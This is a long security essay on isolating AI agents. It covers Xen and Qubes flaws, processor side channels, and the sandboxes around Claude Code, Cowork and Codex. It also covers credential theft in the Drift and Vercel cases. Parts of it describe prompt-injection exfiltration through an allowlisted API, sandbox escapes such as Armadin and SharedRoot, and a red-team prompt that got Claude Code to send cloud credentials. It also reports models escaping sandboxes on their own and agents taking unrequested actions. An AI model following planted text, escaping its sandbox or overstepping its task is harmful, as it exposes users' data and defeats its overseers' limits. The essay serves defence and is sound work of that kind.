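Xen has also been issuing security advisories faster. Their numbering had reached 479 in Qubes OS's *XSAs released on 2026-01-27* (2026) and reached 535 ten months later, according to CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Xen* (2026), a French government notice. Even if Xen skipped a few numbers, that is roughly twice its average rate since 2011. AI is probably part of the reason, since Anthropic used its Claude model to find one of the year's most serious Xen flaws.

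### What advisory counts can't measure

De Gregorio stresses that the bulletins record published flaws, not break-ins. Attackers may never use a published flaw, or may already be using an unpublished one. The count also depends on how hard people look for flaws and how the developers group them, since one bulletin can cover several.

The flaw that Anthropic found affects every version of Xen from 4.6 onward, released in 2015, so it was present throughout the flat period without adding to the count. The jump in 2026 may therefore reflect the discovery of old flaws more than the appearance of new ones. If so, an updated Qubes computer could be safer now than in 2025, even though the count is higher.

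The 79.8% figure is useful for deciding which updates to watch, because someone who relied on Qubes and followed only news of its own code would have missed most of the published flaws. It doesn't prove that Qubes' own code is better written. Qubes has much less of its own code than outside code, so one would expect fewer bulletins about it.

### One flaw that opened every qube

The flaw that Anthropic discovered, which Xen disclosed on November 3, 2026, let a malicious virtual machine read and write the memory of any other on the same computer, including dom0. It was in a feature that copies data between machines, according to The Hacker News' *Xen Hypervisor Flaws Let One Malicious VM Read and Write Any Other* (2026). Xen is supposed to check that each machine has permission to use the memory involved, but to save time it sometimes reused the result of an earlier check when it should have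 checked again.

The flaw affected every supported version of Qubes. All qubes relied on the same check, so having more of them would not have helped. Xen's advisory mentions no attacks that used the flaw, but a second team later found it independently, so an attacker could have too.

Xen had fixed a different flaw in the same copying feature in July. On November 26, it disclosed three more, at least one of which could let a machine keep access to memory it no longer owned. Qubes was affected again, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-119783*.

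To exploit flaws like these, an attacker generally has to run code inside a virtual machine, and a steered agent may provide that opening.

### Every connection is another place for a mistake

On July 28, 2026, Xen published 13 advisories covering 20 flaws, 12 of which might have let a guest reach the host, according to the Russian-language news item *В Xen исправлены 20 уязвимостей, часть из которых позволяет выйти из гостевой* (2026). One of the most serious involved pygrub, a tool that reads a guest's disk to start the guest. In an ordinary setup, a guest might have used this flaw to take control of the host.

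Qubes OS's *XSAs released on 2026-07-28* (2026) explains why eight of the Xen security advisories did not affect the security of Qubes. In five cases, Qubes did not use the faulty feature, such as pygrub, or had turned it off.

Four others did affect it, according to Qubes OS's *Qubes Security Bulletin 116* (2026). One could have let any malicious qube take over the computer. Another could have done so only on systems with certain non-default memory settings. In a default installation, an attacker could use the remaining two only from the small helper machines that imitate hardware for sys-net and sys-usb. To get into a helper machine, the attacker would first need a separate flaw in the imitation software.

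Some connections come from Qubes itself, because its users have to move data between qubes. *Qubes Security Bulletin 118* (August 2026) described a flaw in copying a file from dom0 to another qube. An attacker who had already compromised the receiving qube could use its reply to the transfer to take control of dom0. The flaw affected every version of Qubes until the developers fixed the code that handled the reply. The attacker had to wait for the user to copy a file from dom0, which most users seldom do.

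The policy layer has had flaws too. A 2018 bulletin described a way around its rules. *Qubes Security Bulletin 089* (2023) reported that a malicious qube could corrupt the memory of the program that handles requests, though the Qubes developers knew of no way to exploit the memory flaw.

Software built on Qubes can add its own connections. SecureDrop Workstation, which journalists use to open documents from anonymous sources, runs on Qubes and automatically connects USB devices to qubes. A flaw in this feature could have let a compromised qube attach any device, according to SecureDrop's *Advisory*. The developers fixed the flaw in November 2026 and knew of no attacks.

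Anyone who runs agents in separate virtual machines will face similar choices. Each automatic file transfer or shared device makes the agent more useful, but the code that handles it has to withstand attacks from a hostile virtual machine.

### Leaks through shared processors

Virtual machines on one computer also share its processor. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, a Spectre-type attack in which a malicious guest steals data from the host program that runs it. Processors record a program's past branches to predict the next ones, and the affected processors did not fully separate the guest's record from the host's. The attack works against KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux.

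Another attack, L1TF Reloaded, can steal data from a different customer's virtual machine. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues demonstrated it on Google's cloud by combining two weaknesses that cloud companies considered harmless. The first was a 2018 Intel processor flaw that can expose data in the processor's fastest cache. Cloud companies had defended against it by clearing that cache and not running different customers' machines on the same processor core at the same time. But the hypervisor still shared a core with the attacker's machine, and the second weakness let the researchers make the hypervisor load another machine's data into the cache.

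| | VMScape | L1TF Reloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Data at risk | Secrets held by the host program that runs the guest | Data in other guests |
| Affected processors | All AMD Zen processors and several generations of Intel ones | Older Intel processors |
| Measured speed | 32 bytes a second | 15 hours on average to get a web server's encryption key |
| Fix | Linux clears the prediction record before the host program runs | Linux removed the weak code, and Google added more separation |
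| Cost | About 1% in typical use | A full software fix would be very expensive |

In a post to a security mailing list, Solar Designer (2025) summarized which processors VMScape affects and how Linux fixed it. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* reports how fast the attack leaks data and how much the fix slows the system. Intel (2025) advised its customers to install the Linux updates. VMScape did not affect Xen, because Xen guests communicate with dom0 less directly than KVM guests do with the programs that run them.

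Both attacks are slow, but an attacker may need only a little data. At 32 bytes a second, leaking a megabyte takes about nine hours, while leaking a typical encryption key takes a second once the attacker has located it. A short-lived machine would probably be gone before an attack like L1TF Reloaded finished, but it offers much less protection against a leak that needs only a few minutes.

L1TF Reloaded did less damage on Amazon's cloud because Amazon had removed guests' sensitive data from the memory its hypervisor could reach. Hertogh and colleagues got only harmless information about the host. Amazon's approach limited the harm from a flaw Amazon had not known about, whereas Google's defenses depended on blocking each known attack. Google later added a similar kind of separation and paid the researchers more than $150,000. The researchers attacked only their own machines, with permission,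 and neither company's monitoring detected the attacks.

Compartments can leak information even without a processor flaw. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes how a program in one compartment can learn about another by timing access to files that the operating system keeps in memory. The leak appeared in several kinds of containers and virtual machines, but it revealed only broad patterns, such as certain actions by a website's users and administrators, which is much less serious for an agent's user than revealing a password.

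### How long a known flaw stays open

The Qubes developers usually have a fix ready when they publish a security bulletin. The fix goes into a testing channel first and generally moves to the stable channel after about two weeks. Most users presumably wait for the stable version, so attackers can read about the flaw during those two weeks while these users are still vulnerable.

Qubes published nine bulletins between March 17 and August 28, 2026. If every fix had spent the full two weeks in testing, a user who waited for testing to end would have had at least one published flaw unfixed on about half the days from mid-March to mid-September. This overstates the risk to any one person, since some flaws affected only Intel or only AMD processors, but it is still a lot of time for a system whose isolation depends on so few components.

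Fixes from outside suppliers can take longer. Intel released microcode updates on August 11, and Qubes OS's *Qubes Security Bulletin 117* (2026) followed on August 28. After two weeks of testing, the fix would have reached ordinary users about a month after Intel published it. Qubes put its fix for the November flaw into testing the same day Xen disclosed the flaw, while three versions of the Debian operating system still lacked a fix a day later.

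A user can shorten the wait by installing updates from the testing channel, at some risk of new bugs. Xen updates also require restarting dom0, which means restarting the whole computer. An urgent Xen fix would therefore interrupt every agent session on the machine.

### The price of one machine per activity

Qubes needs at least 6 GB of memory, and its developers recommend 16 GB, according to OpenNET's *Обновление ОС Qubes 4.3.2, использующей виртуализацию для изоляции приложений* (2026). The processor must have hardware support for running virtual machines and for restricting which memory each device can use. The developers have not tested graphics hardware from AMD and Nvidia enough to recommend it over Intel's.

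Memory is the main limit because each running qube needs its own operating system as well as its programs. If dom0 and the network and USB machines use 4 GB in total and each activity needs 2 GB, a computer with 16 GB can run six activities at once, but one with 6 GB can run only one. Site isolation in Chrome takes far less memory, adding about a tenth to the browser's use, because its processes share one operating system.

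Qubes can save memory by moving it from idle qubes to busy ones. But the program that does this runs in dom0 and is on the list of security-critical components. One of July's Xen flaws affected only systems with certain memory-balancing settings. Sharing a base system saves disk space and lets one update serve many qubes, but also gives a malicious program a way into all of them.

Disposable machines also take time to start, because each one has to boot an operating system before the agent can open a page. Users may accept that wait for an hour of research, but not for checking one price. A user bothered by the wait or the memory use may put shopping and mail in the same qube, and an agent sent to buy a kettle could then reach the mail again.

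## Sandboxes and virtual machines built for agents

On Qubes, the user decides which activities share a virtual machine, and an impatient user may decide badly. Companies that sell agents usually set up the compartment themselves, though the user still chooses which folders and accounts to connect.

Anthropic has used three designs. Claude Code, its coding agent, can run commands on the user's computer inside an operating-system sandbox. Claude's chat product runs code in short-lived containers on Anthropic's servers. Cowork, its agent for office work, originally ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer, but most new sessions now run in the cloud.

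### Where the commands run

Unlike the browser containers described earlier, a software container is a group of processes with its own view of files and the network. It normally shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let hostile code escape. Anthropic hardens its chat containers with gVisor, which handles most of the code's system requests in place of the host's kernel, exposing less of it to attack.

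| | Claude Code sandbox | Chat container | Cowork's local virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | The user's computer | Anthropic's servers | A Linux guest on the user's computer |
| What separates them from the host | Operating-system restrictions | gVisor and the container | The hypervisor |
| Files within reach by design | Can read most of the computer, but write only in the project folder | The session's own files | Folders the user has connected |
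| What remains after the session | Changes to the project | Nothing in the container | Changes to connected folders |

The Claude Code sandbox is the lightest of the three because it doesn't start a second operating system. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, it relies on restrictions built into macOS and Linux, and any program a command starts inherits the same limits. But the sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files follow a separate set of permission rules, and when Claude operates other apps through the screen, it uses the user's real desktop.

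Commands can also run without the sandbox. If a command fails because of the sandbox's restrictions, Claude can ask the user to let it run outside them. As of May 2026, if the sandbox could not start, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands unprotected by default. A company can change both settings, and it probably should if it relies on the sandbox for security.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that a hostile project could exploit as soon as a developer opened it. Claude Code processed some of the project's settings before asking whether to trust the folder. One flaw let a project run code, and another could leak the user's Anthropic API keys. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing those settings.

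Anthropic gave Cowork a stronger boundary because its users are less able to supervise the agent. Programmers can often judge whether a command is safe, but Anthropic did not expect office workers to. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside the machine had the authority to grant the agent an exception.

Under this arrangement, Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, and it couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the agent loop, the program that queries the model and acts on its output, onto the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine. It also moved local connectors, which link the agent to other software on the computer, onto the host.

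The virtual machine still confines any code the agent runs, so Anthropic says moving the agent loop had minimal effect on security. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the agent in a local session now reads and edits files and fetches web pages from the host, where an application's permission checks, rather than the hypervisor, limit it. A bug in those checks could expose files even if the virtual machine worked perfectly.

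Local sessions on one computer appear to share a single virtual machine, which gives each session its own Linux user. An attacker who gained full control of the virtual machine could therefore reach the other sessions.

According to OpenAI's launch announcement in May 2025, its coding agent Codex ran each task in its own cloud container. A setup script installed the software the task needed, and OpenAI then turned off internet access while the agent worked. The following month, OpenAI let users turn access back on and limit it to chosen domains and to requests that only fetch data. Even these requests can send data out in their web addresses, as Trail of Bits showed with search queries.

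### Why file and network limits need each other

Suppose planted text steers a coding agent while it works on a web shop. The developer's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, are in a different folder.

If the sandbox restricts only file access, the agent can't read the keys, but it can still send the attacker the shop's code and any customer data in the project folder.

If the sandbox limits only the network, the agent can read the keys but can't send them out directly. It might instead change a startup file that the computer later runs outside the sandbox, where the network is open and the file's commands could send the keys to the attacker.

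Anthropic therefore tells users that they need both limits. By default, Claude Code's sandbox blocks writing outside the project, which protects the startup files, but allows reading almost everywhere. Unless the user has blocked access to the folder that holds the keys, only the network limit stops a sandboxed command from sending them out. After an internal exercise in which Claude Code was tricked into sending out cloud credentials, Anthropic concluded that only these two kinds of limits would have prevented the leak.

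A careless exception can cancel a sandbox's protections. For example, a developer might let sandboxed commands contact the service that controls Docker, a popular container system. That service can start programs with access to the whole host, so a command that can control it can bypass the sandbox.

### How a proxy enforces an allowlist

Claude Code limits network access with a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of others. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, and a connection goes through these steps:

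1. A command in the sandbox tries to reach a website. The operating system blocks direct connections, so the request has to go through the proxy.
2. The proxy compares the name of the requested site with the allowlist.
3. If the name is on the list, the proxy makes the connection and passes data in both directions.
4. If the name is missing, the proxy holds the request while Claude Code asks the user. A company can have it refuse such requests automatically.

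The proxy has to be outside the sandbox because hostile code may control everything inside. If that code could edit the list of allowed sites, it could add the attacker's site.

The proxy in Claude Code allows or blocks connections based on the site name that the command supplies, without decrypting the traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to give an approved name while reaching a different site. A company that needs a stricter check can install its own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic, but that proxy would have access to every password and private file that passed through it.

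Even an accurate check of the destination may allow too much. Millions of people can store files on GitHub, so an agent with access to github.com could send data to a stranger's account there. After a similar problem in Cowork, Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that address, rather than treating the list as a filter on destinations.

### Three ways past Cowork's limits

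Three security companies published ways around Cowork's limits in 2026. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared in January. Armadin's findings became public on July 1, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk*. Accomplish AI disclosed an attack called SharedRoot on July 23, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*.

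| Case | What the attacker needs first | Boundary involved | What crossed it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | A hostile file that the user gives to Cowork | The network allowlist | The user's files, sent to the attacker's Anthropic account | Anthropic restricted which requests could reach its service |
| Armadin | Code already running on the user's Windows computer | Limits inside the virtual machine, and its allowlist | Commands with full control of the guest, and data sent to any address | Anthropic said it did not qualify as a security issue |
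| SharedRoot | Control of a local session on a Mac | User limits inside the guest, and its shared files | Access to files across the Mac | Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix, and Cowork later defaulted to the cloud |

### An approved address

PromptArmor published the upload attack described in the first section two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. The attack sent files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's service without breaking out of the virtual machine. Cowork could not work without that service, so the allowlist had to include it. The user saw no request for approval.

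The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. PromptArmor also got Claude Opus 4.5 to leak customer records by the same route, although that model was known to resist planted text better.

According to PromptArmor, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found the same weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged his report without fixing the problem. Cowork had the same flaw, along with access to folders on people's own computers. Anthropic advised users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor thought this was too much to ask of people who are not programmers, which seems fair, since the hostile text can be invisible.

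Anthropic eventually fixed the problem by checking each request for the session's own token. It put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. The check stops a steered agent from using an attacker's account, but an attacker with full control of the virtual machine, which Armadin and Accomplish AI both gained, might be able to tamper with it.

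### An attacker already on the computer

Armadin's attack started on the host and went into the virtual machine. On Windows, a background service passes commands from the Claude app to the virtual machine and accepts them only from programs that Anthropic has signed. Armadin ran its own code inside one of those signed programs, so the service accepted its commands.

The service then failed to check two settings in those commands. One let Armadin run programs as any user in the guest, including root, the user with full control. The other let Armadin replace the network allowlist. The service also relied on each program to stay within its own session. The allowlist could restrict ordinary code in the guest, but not anyone who could send commands to the service.

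Armadin reported the problem on March 20, and Anthropic rejected the report four days later because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer. Chromium's developers make a similar argument about browser profiles. The argument is somewhat convincing here, since malicious software running as the user can usually read the user's files without using Cowork.

But such software may still gain from the attack, which gives it full control of a Linux machine with unrestricted network access, and the computer's security software can't see inside that machine. Anthropic acknowledges the lack of visibility and lets administrators export event logs after the fact, but those logs don't provide live monitoring. Armadin recommends that companies remove the Claude app if they don't need Cowork.

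A separate Cowork flaw also requires the attacker to have code on the computer, yet it has an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, some Mac versions started the virtual machine without checking whether another program had altered its disk image. An attacker could use this to run code in every later session and reach the folders shared with the virtual machine. The entry shows that people outside Anthropic sometimes catalog flaws with this precondition, though it doesn't oblige Anthropic to count them as serious.

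Armadin's chain is the least alarming of the three cases for someone worried mainly about planted text, because an agent steered by such text can't start the chain if it can only run code inside the guest. A malicious local connector runs on the host, so it might be able to start the chain.

### A file boundary inside the guest

SharedRoot worked in the opposite direction, from the guest to the user's Mac. Accomplish AI connected one folder to a new Cowork session and sent a short message. The agent then read and changed files outside that folder without asking for permission. The agent could access anything the Mac user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

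The attack combined two weaknesses. The virtual machine had access to the Mac's file system, which only the guest's root user was supposed to be able to use. A flaw in the Linux kernel let an ordinary session user become root. According to TechRadar, Linux developers had fixed that flaw in mid-June, but the fix protects a virtual machine only after its kernel is updated.

Hypervisors normally protect the host even when an attacker controls the guest's kernel. Here the attacker could reach the host's files without breaking the hypervisor, because Cowork had already shared them with the guest. The guest's kernel enforced the limit on which files a session could open, and the attacker had compromised that kernel. If Cowork had shared only the connected folder, even root in the guest couldn't have reached the other files.

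Anthropic had written in May that Cowork's original design gave the guest narrower access to the host, limited to the connected folder and a settings folder. Anthropic had changed parts of Cowork since then, so this account may have been accurate for the first version. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) had praised the account because companies rarely document their sandboxes in enough detail for outsiders to judge them. SharedRoot is a reason to test the product as well as read its documentation.

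Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 people running local sessions on Macs were exposed, though The Next Web reports no attacks on users. Anthropic closed the report as "informative." The next version of Cowork ran new sessions in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem. Users who kept local sessions remained exposed unless they tightened the settings.

### Cowork in the cloud

Since October 6, 2026, all new Cowork tasks on individual plans have run in the cloud, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Those users can still finish tasks they had already started on their computers, and companies can still use local sessions on existing installations.

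Anthropic presents the move as a convenience, because the agent keeps working after the user closes the laptop and the user can check on it from a phone. Anthropic doesn't mention SharedRoot as a reason, and the timing alone doesn't show that the attack prompted the move.

Anthropic gives each cloud session a new sandbox and destroys it when the session ends. The sandbox can't reach private network addresses, such as those of a company's internal sites, or the special addresses where cloud machines often get credentials. All outgoing traffic goes through a proxy that the sandbox can't bypass or reconfigure. Passwords and long-lived tokens for connected services stay outside the sandbox, and separate servers make the calls to those services.

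The SharedRoot route does not work in this design because the user's computer is not attached to the sandbox. If the agent needs a local file, it requests it from the Claude app on the computer, which checks that the file is in a connected folder and sends a copy. This works only while the app is open.

Cloud sessions can still reach the user's computer through the app, and not only to fetch files. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, they can also use local connectors, control a browser and operate other apps on the screen. A steered agent could misuse any of these that the user had enabled, without exploiting a kernel flaw. Cloud sessions also share memory with the user's chats, whereas local sessions have none.

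Moving to the cloud also means that the agent's code runs on infrastructure shared with other customers. Users depend on Anthropic to keep customers apart, including against attacks on shared processors like those in the previous section. Copies of local files also go to Anthropic's servers. This is probably a good exchange for most people, since Anthropic can fix a flaw on its servers at once, without waiting for each user to install an update. It may not suit a law firm that has promised to keep documents on its own machines.

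### A boundary that wasn't there

A compartment can also fail because someone assumed a boundary that nobody set up. Suppose testers give an agent a hacking exercise and tell it that every target is simulated, but a wrong setting has left the test environment connected to the internet. The agent could then attack a real company's systems without breaking out of anything. An operator can catch this mistake by trying to reach an outside address from within the compartment before starting the agent. OpenAI disclosed a different kind of failure in July, in which its models escaped a sandbox and then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to The Next Web.

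### What researchers have measured

The Cowork cases prove that particular boundaries failed, but a buyer can't use them to judge which design fails least often. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) looked for such evidence in 39 papers published between 2023 and 2026. Five propose ways to isolate agents, six propose permission systems, and another six test how agents behave when they have a chance to do harm or break out.

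A denylist names the commands an agent may not run. A project called ShellSieve tested 1,709 denylists that developers had posted on GitHub, and between 69.0% and 98.6% of them were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass. Denylists are hard to get right because there are usually several commands that do the same thing, and a developer has to think of them all.

An operating-system sandbox doesn't have this weakness. If it blocks access to a folder, it blocks every command that tries to open the folder, including ones nobody thought to list. The ShellSieve result is therefore a good reason to use a sandbox instead of a denylist, but it provides little evidence about how well sandboxes work.

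SandboxEscapeBench put models in containers with deliberate weaknesses, such as bad settings or known kernel flaws, and found that capable models could locate and exploit them. Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox to finish a task, without any attacker asking them to. Companies should therefore expect capable agents to find weaknesses in a badly configured sandbox. The benchmark doesn't measure how often these agents would escape an up-to-date, properly configured container.

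IsolateGPT, which keeps an agent's third-party apps apart and makes them communicate through controlled channels, added less than 30% performance overhead to most queries in tests. DeltaBox can save or restore a sandbox in a few milliseconds by storing only what has changed. That would make it practical to undo an agent's mistakes on the local disk, though not to take back an email it has already sent.

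Rashidi found no paper that tested an isolation system and a permission system on the same set of attacks, so it is unclear which one stops more attacks or how much a company gains by using both. The review also describes no test that runs the same agent in a command sandbox, a container and a virtual machine. Rashidi's search was not exhaustive, so such a test may exist, but it evidently hasn't become standard practice.

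Developers also tend to test their defenses against attacks they wrote themselves. For example, ceLLMate's 12 attacks all required actions that its policies already forbade. Rashidi suggests that developers rerun their tests with the bypasses from ShellSieve, which are already available. This would take little effort, but it would mostly help with defenses that examine commands. It would not have revealed the flaw in Cowork's allowlist, which involved an ordinary command and an approved destination.

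In May 2026 the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin included coding agents for the first time, with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as targets. Contestants had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use, and persuading a model to say something forbidden did not count. They demonstrated flaws in all three products, though the companies already knew about some of the flaws in Claude Code and Codex. This is better evidence than a developer's own test, but it shows only what skilled contestants can do with prize money at stake and doesn't measure how often such attacks happen.

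Nothing in Rashidi's collection measures how often people write the wrong policy, though the permission systems all rely on their rules being correct. In PromptArmor's attack, Cowork enforced its allowlist exactly as written. The mistake was in what the list allowed, so a stronger virtual machine would not have helped.

The studies also don't settle what to do when an agent oversteps without an attacker involved. One group ran four agent products through 500 harmless tasks, for about 7,500 runs, and counted actions that the user had not requested. When the researchers removed a sentence stating what the agent was authorized to do, Claude Code's rate rose from 0% to 17.1%. Anthropic has an automatic check that catches about 83% of overeager actions before Claude Code carries them out. A sandbox can keep the rest from affecting other folders, but it won't stop the agent from deleting the wrong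 file in the project it was told to work on.

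## Shared credentials

A sandbox controls what a program can do on the machine where it runs. But the user's mail, bank account and code repository are usually on other companies' servers, which let in anyone who presents the right credential. If a credential leaks from a compartment, or two compartments share one, an attacker can reach the user's data without breaking any local boundary.

### What an agent may be holding

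A session cookie keeps a browser logged in after the user enters a password. A delegated access token lets an app use part of someone's account without the password. For example, when a user clicks "Allow" to connect a calendar to an assistant, the calendar service gives the assistant a token, usually through a standard called OAuth. An API key identifies a program or its owner to a service, such as a cloud provider. A signing key lets its owner sign software or messages so that others can check where they came from.

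| Credential | What it opens | How long it usually works | Does a copy work on another machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session cookie | One logged-in account | Until it expires or the site ends the session, which can take months | Usually, unless the site ties it to one device |
| Password | The whole account, often including its security settings | Until someone changes it | Yes, but the site may also ask for a second proof of identity |
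| Delegated access token | The parts of an account that the user agreed to share | Often about an hour, but many apps also hold a refresh token that gets new ones | Usually, unless the service ties it to one app or network |
| API key | The functions that the service allows for that key | Often until someone cancels it | Usually |
| Signing key | The power to sign as its owner | Until others stop trusting it | Yes, unless special hardware holds the key |

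Malicious programs often copy cookies from a browser's files or memory and send them to criminals, who bundle and sell them, according to Help Net Security's *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials* (2026). *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) announced a defense, which Chrome 146 for Windows introduced in April 2026. The browser keeps a private key in the computer's security hardware and uses it to renew short-lived cookies, so a stolen cookie soon stops working elsewhere. Google turned this on by default for users of its Workspace office software in May, according to its *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Each website has to support the feature, and it doesn't protect against a steered agent, because the agent uses the cookie in the browser it was issued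 to.

### Where separate compartments meet

Suppose a programmer keeps a hobby project in one virtual machine and an employer's project in another, with the same GitHub token in both. An attacker takes over the hobby machine. The hypervisor keeps the attacker out of the work machine, but the attacker can use the token to read and change the employer's code on GitHub. When the work machine next downloads the project and runs it, the attacker's code runs there too.

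The hypervisor can't prevent this because each machine has only made an ordinary connection to GitHub. GitHub accepts the requests because the token is valid.

Giving each machine its own token doesn't help much if both tokens open every repository. The programmer could revoke one token without affecting the other, but either machine could still change both projects. Keeping the projects separate requires limiting each machine's token to that machine's project. Browser agents that reuse the user's cookies have the same problem, because every session reaches a site as the same logged-in user.

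### An email account that resets the other passwords

The assistant in the first section's example could reach the user's email, bank account, calendar, code repository and the public web. When each task had its own session and login, an attacker who compromised one session could directly reach only one of these. But the bank, the calendar service and the code repository may all send password-reset links to the email account, so an attacker who compromised the email session could use those links to get into the other accounts.

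| Compromised session | Assets reached without resets | Assets reached with resets | With resets, if one login covers email and calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Calendar | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Bank | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Code repository | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Public web | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

An attacker who compromises the email session can now use password resets to reach everything except the public web, which has no password. In the last column, one account covers both email and calendar, as is common. If the calendar session's login opens the whole account, a poisoned calendar invitation can give an attacker access to the email and, through a password reset, to the bank.

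The earlier formula for the blast radius counted only the assets that a session's logins open directly. If $L_0$ is that set of logins, $A(\ell)$ is the set of assets that login $\ell$ opens, and $R(a)$ is the set of logins that asset $a$ can reset, then

$$L_{n+1} = L_n \cup \bigcup_{\ell \in L_n}\ \bigcup_{a \in A(\ell)} R(a).$$

The procedure repeats this step until no new logins appear, then counts the assets that the final set opens. The averages in the table treat all five sessions as equally likely targets. The email session reads messages from strangers, so it is probably a more likely target than the bank session, which would make the true average higher.

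An email session with read-only access can still get into the bank account, because the agent only has to read the reset link. If the bank also required something the session can't reach, such as a passkey on the user's phone, the session would reach three assets instead of four.

A 2026 break-in at the web hosting company Vercel began at Context AI, whose office software let AI agents act in users' other applications. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), an intruder probably stole some users' OAuth tokens, and one of those tokens gave access to a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account. The employee had signed up for the software with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

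Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over this Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and then read settings that customers had not marked as sensitive, which could include passwords and API keys for the customers' own systems. Vercel warned that deleting a Vercel account would not make those secrets safe, so customers had to replace them. Vercel doesn't specify whether the attacker got into the employee's Vercel account by resetting a password or by using Google's sign-in service. The tokens stored for the agents gave the attacker enough access to do this without steering an agent.

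### The Salesloft Drift theft

A larger theft in August 2025 involved Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies had given Drift an OAuth token for Salesforce, where they kept customer records. According to SecurityWeek, Drift's owner, Salesloft, said that attackers had been in its GitHub account between March and June. They later got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the companies' tokens.

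Google researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used these tokens to export data from Salesforce from August 8 until at least August 18. The attackers then searched the data for more credentials, such as passwords and Amazon cloud keys. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations." Not all of them necessarily lost data. By the time CyberScoop published *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, nearly 40 companies had publicly said they were affected.

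The attackers bypassed the customers' own boundaries by connecting directly to Salesforce with OAuth tokens that it had issued. Their requests did not pass through any customer's laptop, sandbox or office network. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) explains that an OAuth token works without a password or a second proof of identity, so the attackers didn't have to enter either. Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

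The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) reported that the attacker first entered its Salesforce account on August 12 and spent several days exploring. On August 17, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all, and found no sign of misuse. Two years earlier, attackers had used a token stolen from the login company Okta to get into Cloudflare's Okta account, according to Cloudflare (2023).

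Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on August 20. This cut off the attackers without each customer having to act. Cloudflare, for example, did not learn of the theft until three days later. On August 28, Google confirmed that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Workspace accounts, and it revoked those tokens too. But the attackers kept the data they had copied, and revoking the tokens did not cancel any passwords or keys in it.

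Okta was also a Drift customer, and the attackers had its token. But Okta had set Salesforce to accept the token only from approved network addresses, so their attempts to use it failed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this the most important control in preventing a breach. The same control protected Okta again that autumn, when attackers stole tokens from another supplier, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025). The security company Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July, but its token still worked when the attackers used it in August. Zscaler told CyberScoop that it had planned to retire the token by the end of that month, after making sure nothing still depended on it.

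Restricting addresses takes a lot of work, since each supplier has to provide a list and each service has to support the restriction. It also wouldn't stop an attacker who sent requests from Drift's own servers. A steered agent would pass the check too, because its requests would come from an allowed address.

### A request that looked routine

In February 2026, Anthropic tested an attack that came through the user. A researcher sent an employee an email that looked like a normal request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt read like ordinary setup instructions, but one step asked the agent to read the user's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 runs.

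Anthropic's model-based safeguards check for actions that don't match what the user wants. In this case the user had given the instructions, so the safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed them too. It therefore concluded that only file and network limits would have prevented the leak, because those limits apply regardless of the request's apparent purpose.

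The 25 runs all used the same prompt, so they measure how reliably that prompt worked, not how often such attacks succeed in general. A newer model might question the suspicious step. But legitimate setup instructions sometimes need cloud credentials too, so a model that refused every such request would be less useful, and one that judged each request could still make mistakes. Anthropic's conclusion therefore seems right, though a network block would also have to cover any approved site where the attacker could receive the data.

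According to the developer blog Arrange Act Assert, Claude Code has had an option since version 2.1.187 that stops sandboxed commands from reading credential files the user names and removes sensitive settings before each command runs. The user also has to add a matching rule for Claude Code's own file-reading tool, which the sandbox doesn't cover.

### Keeping the real token outside the sandbox

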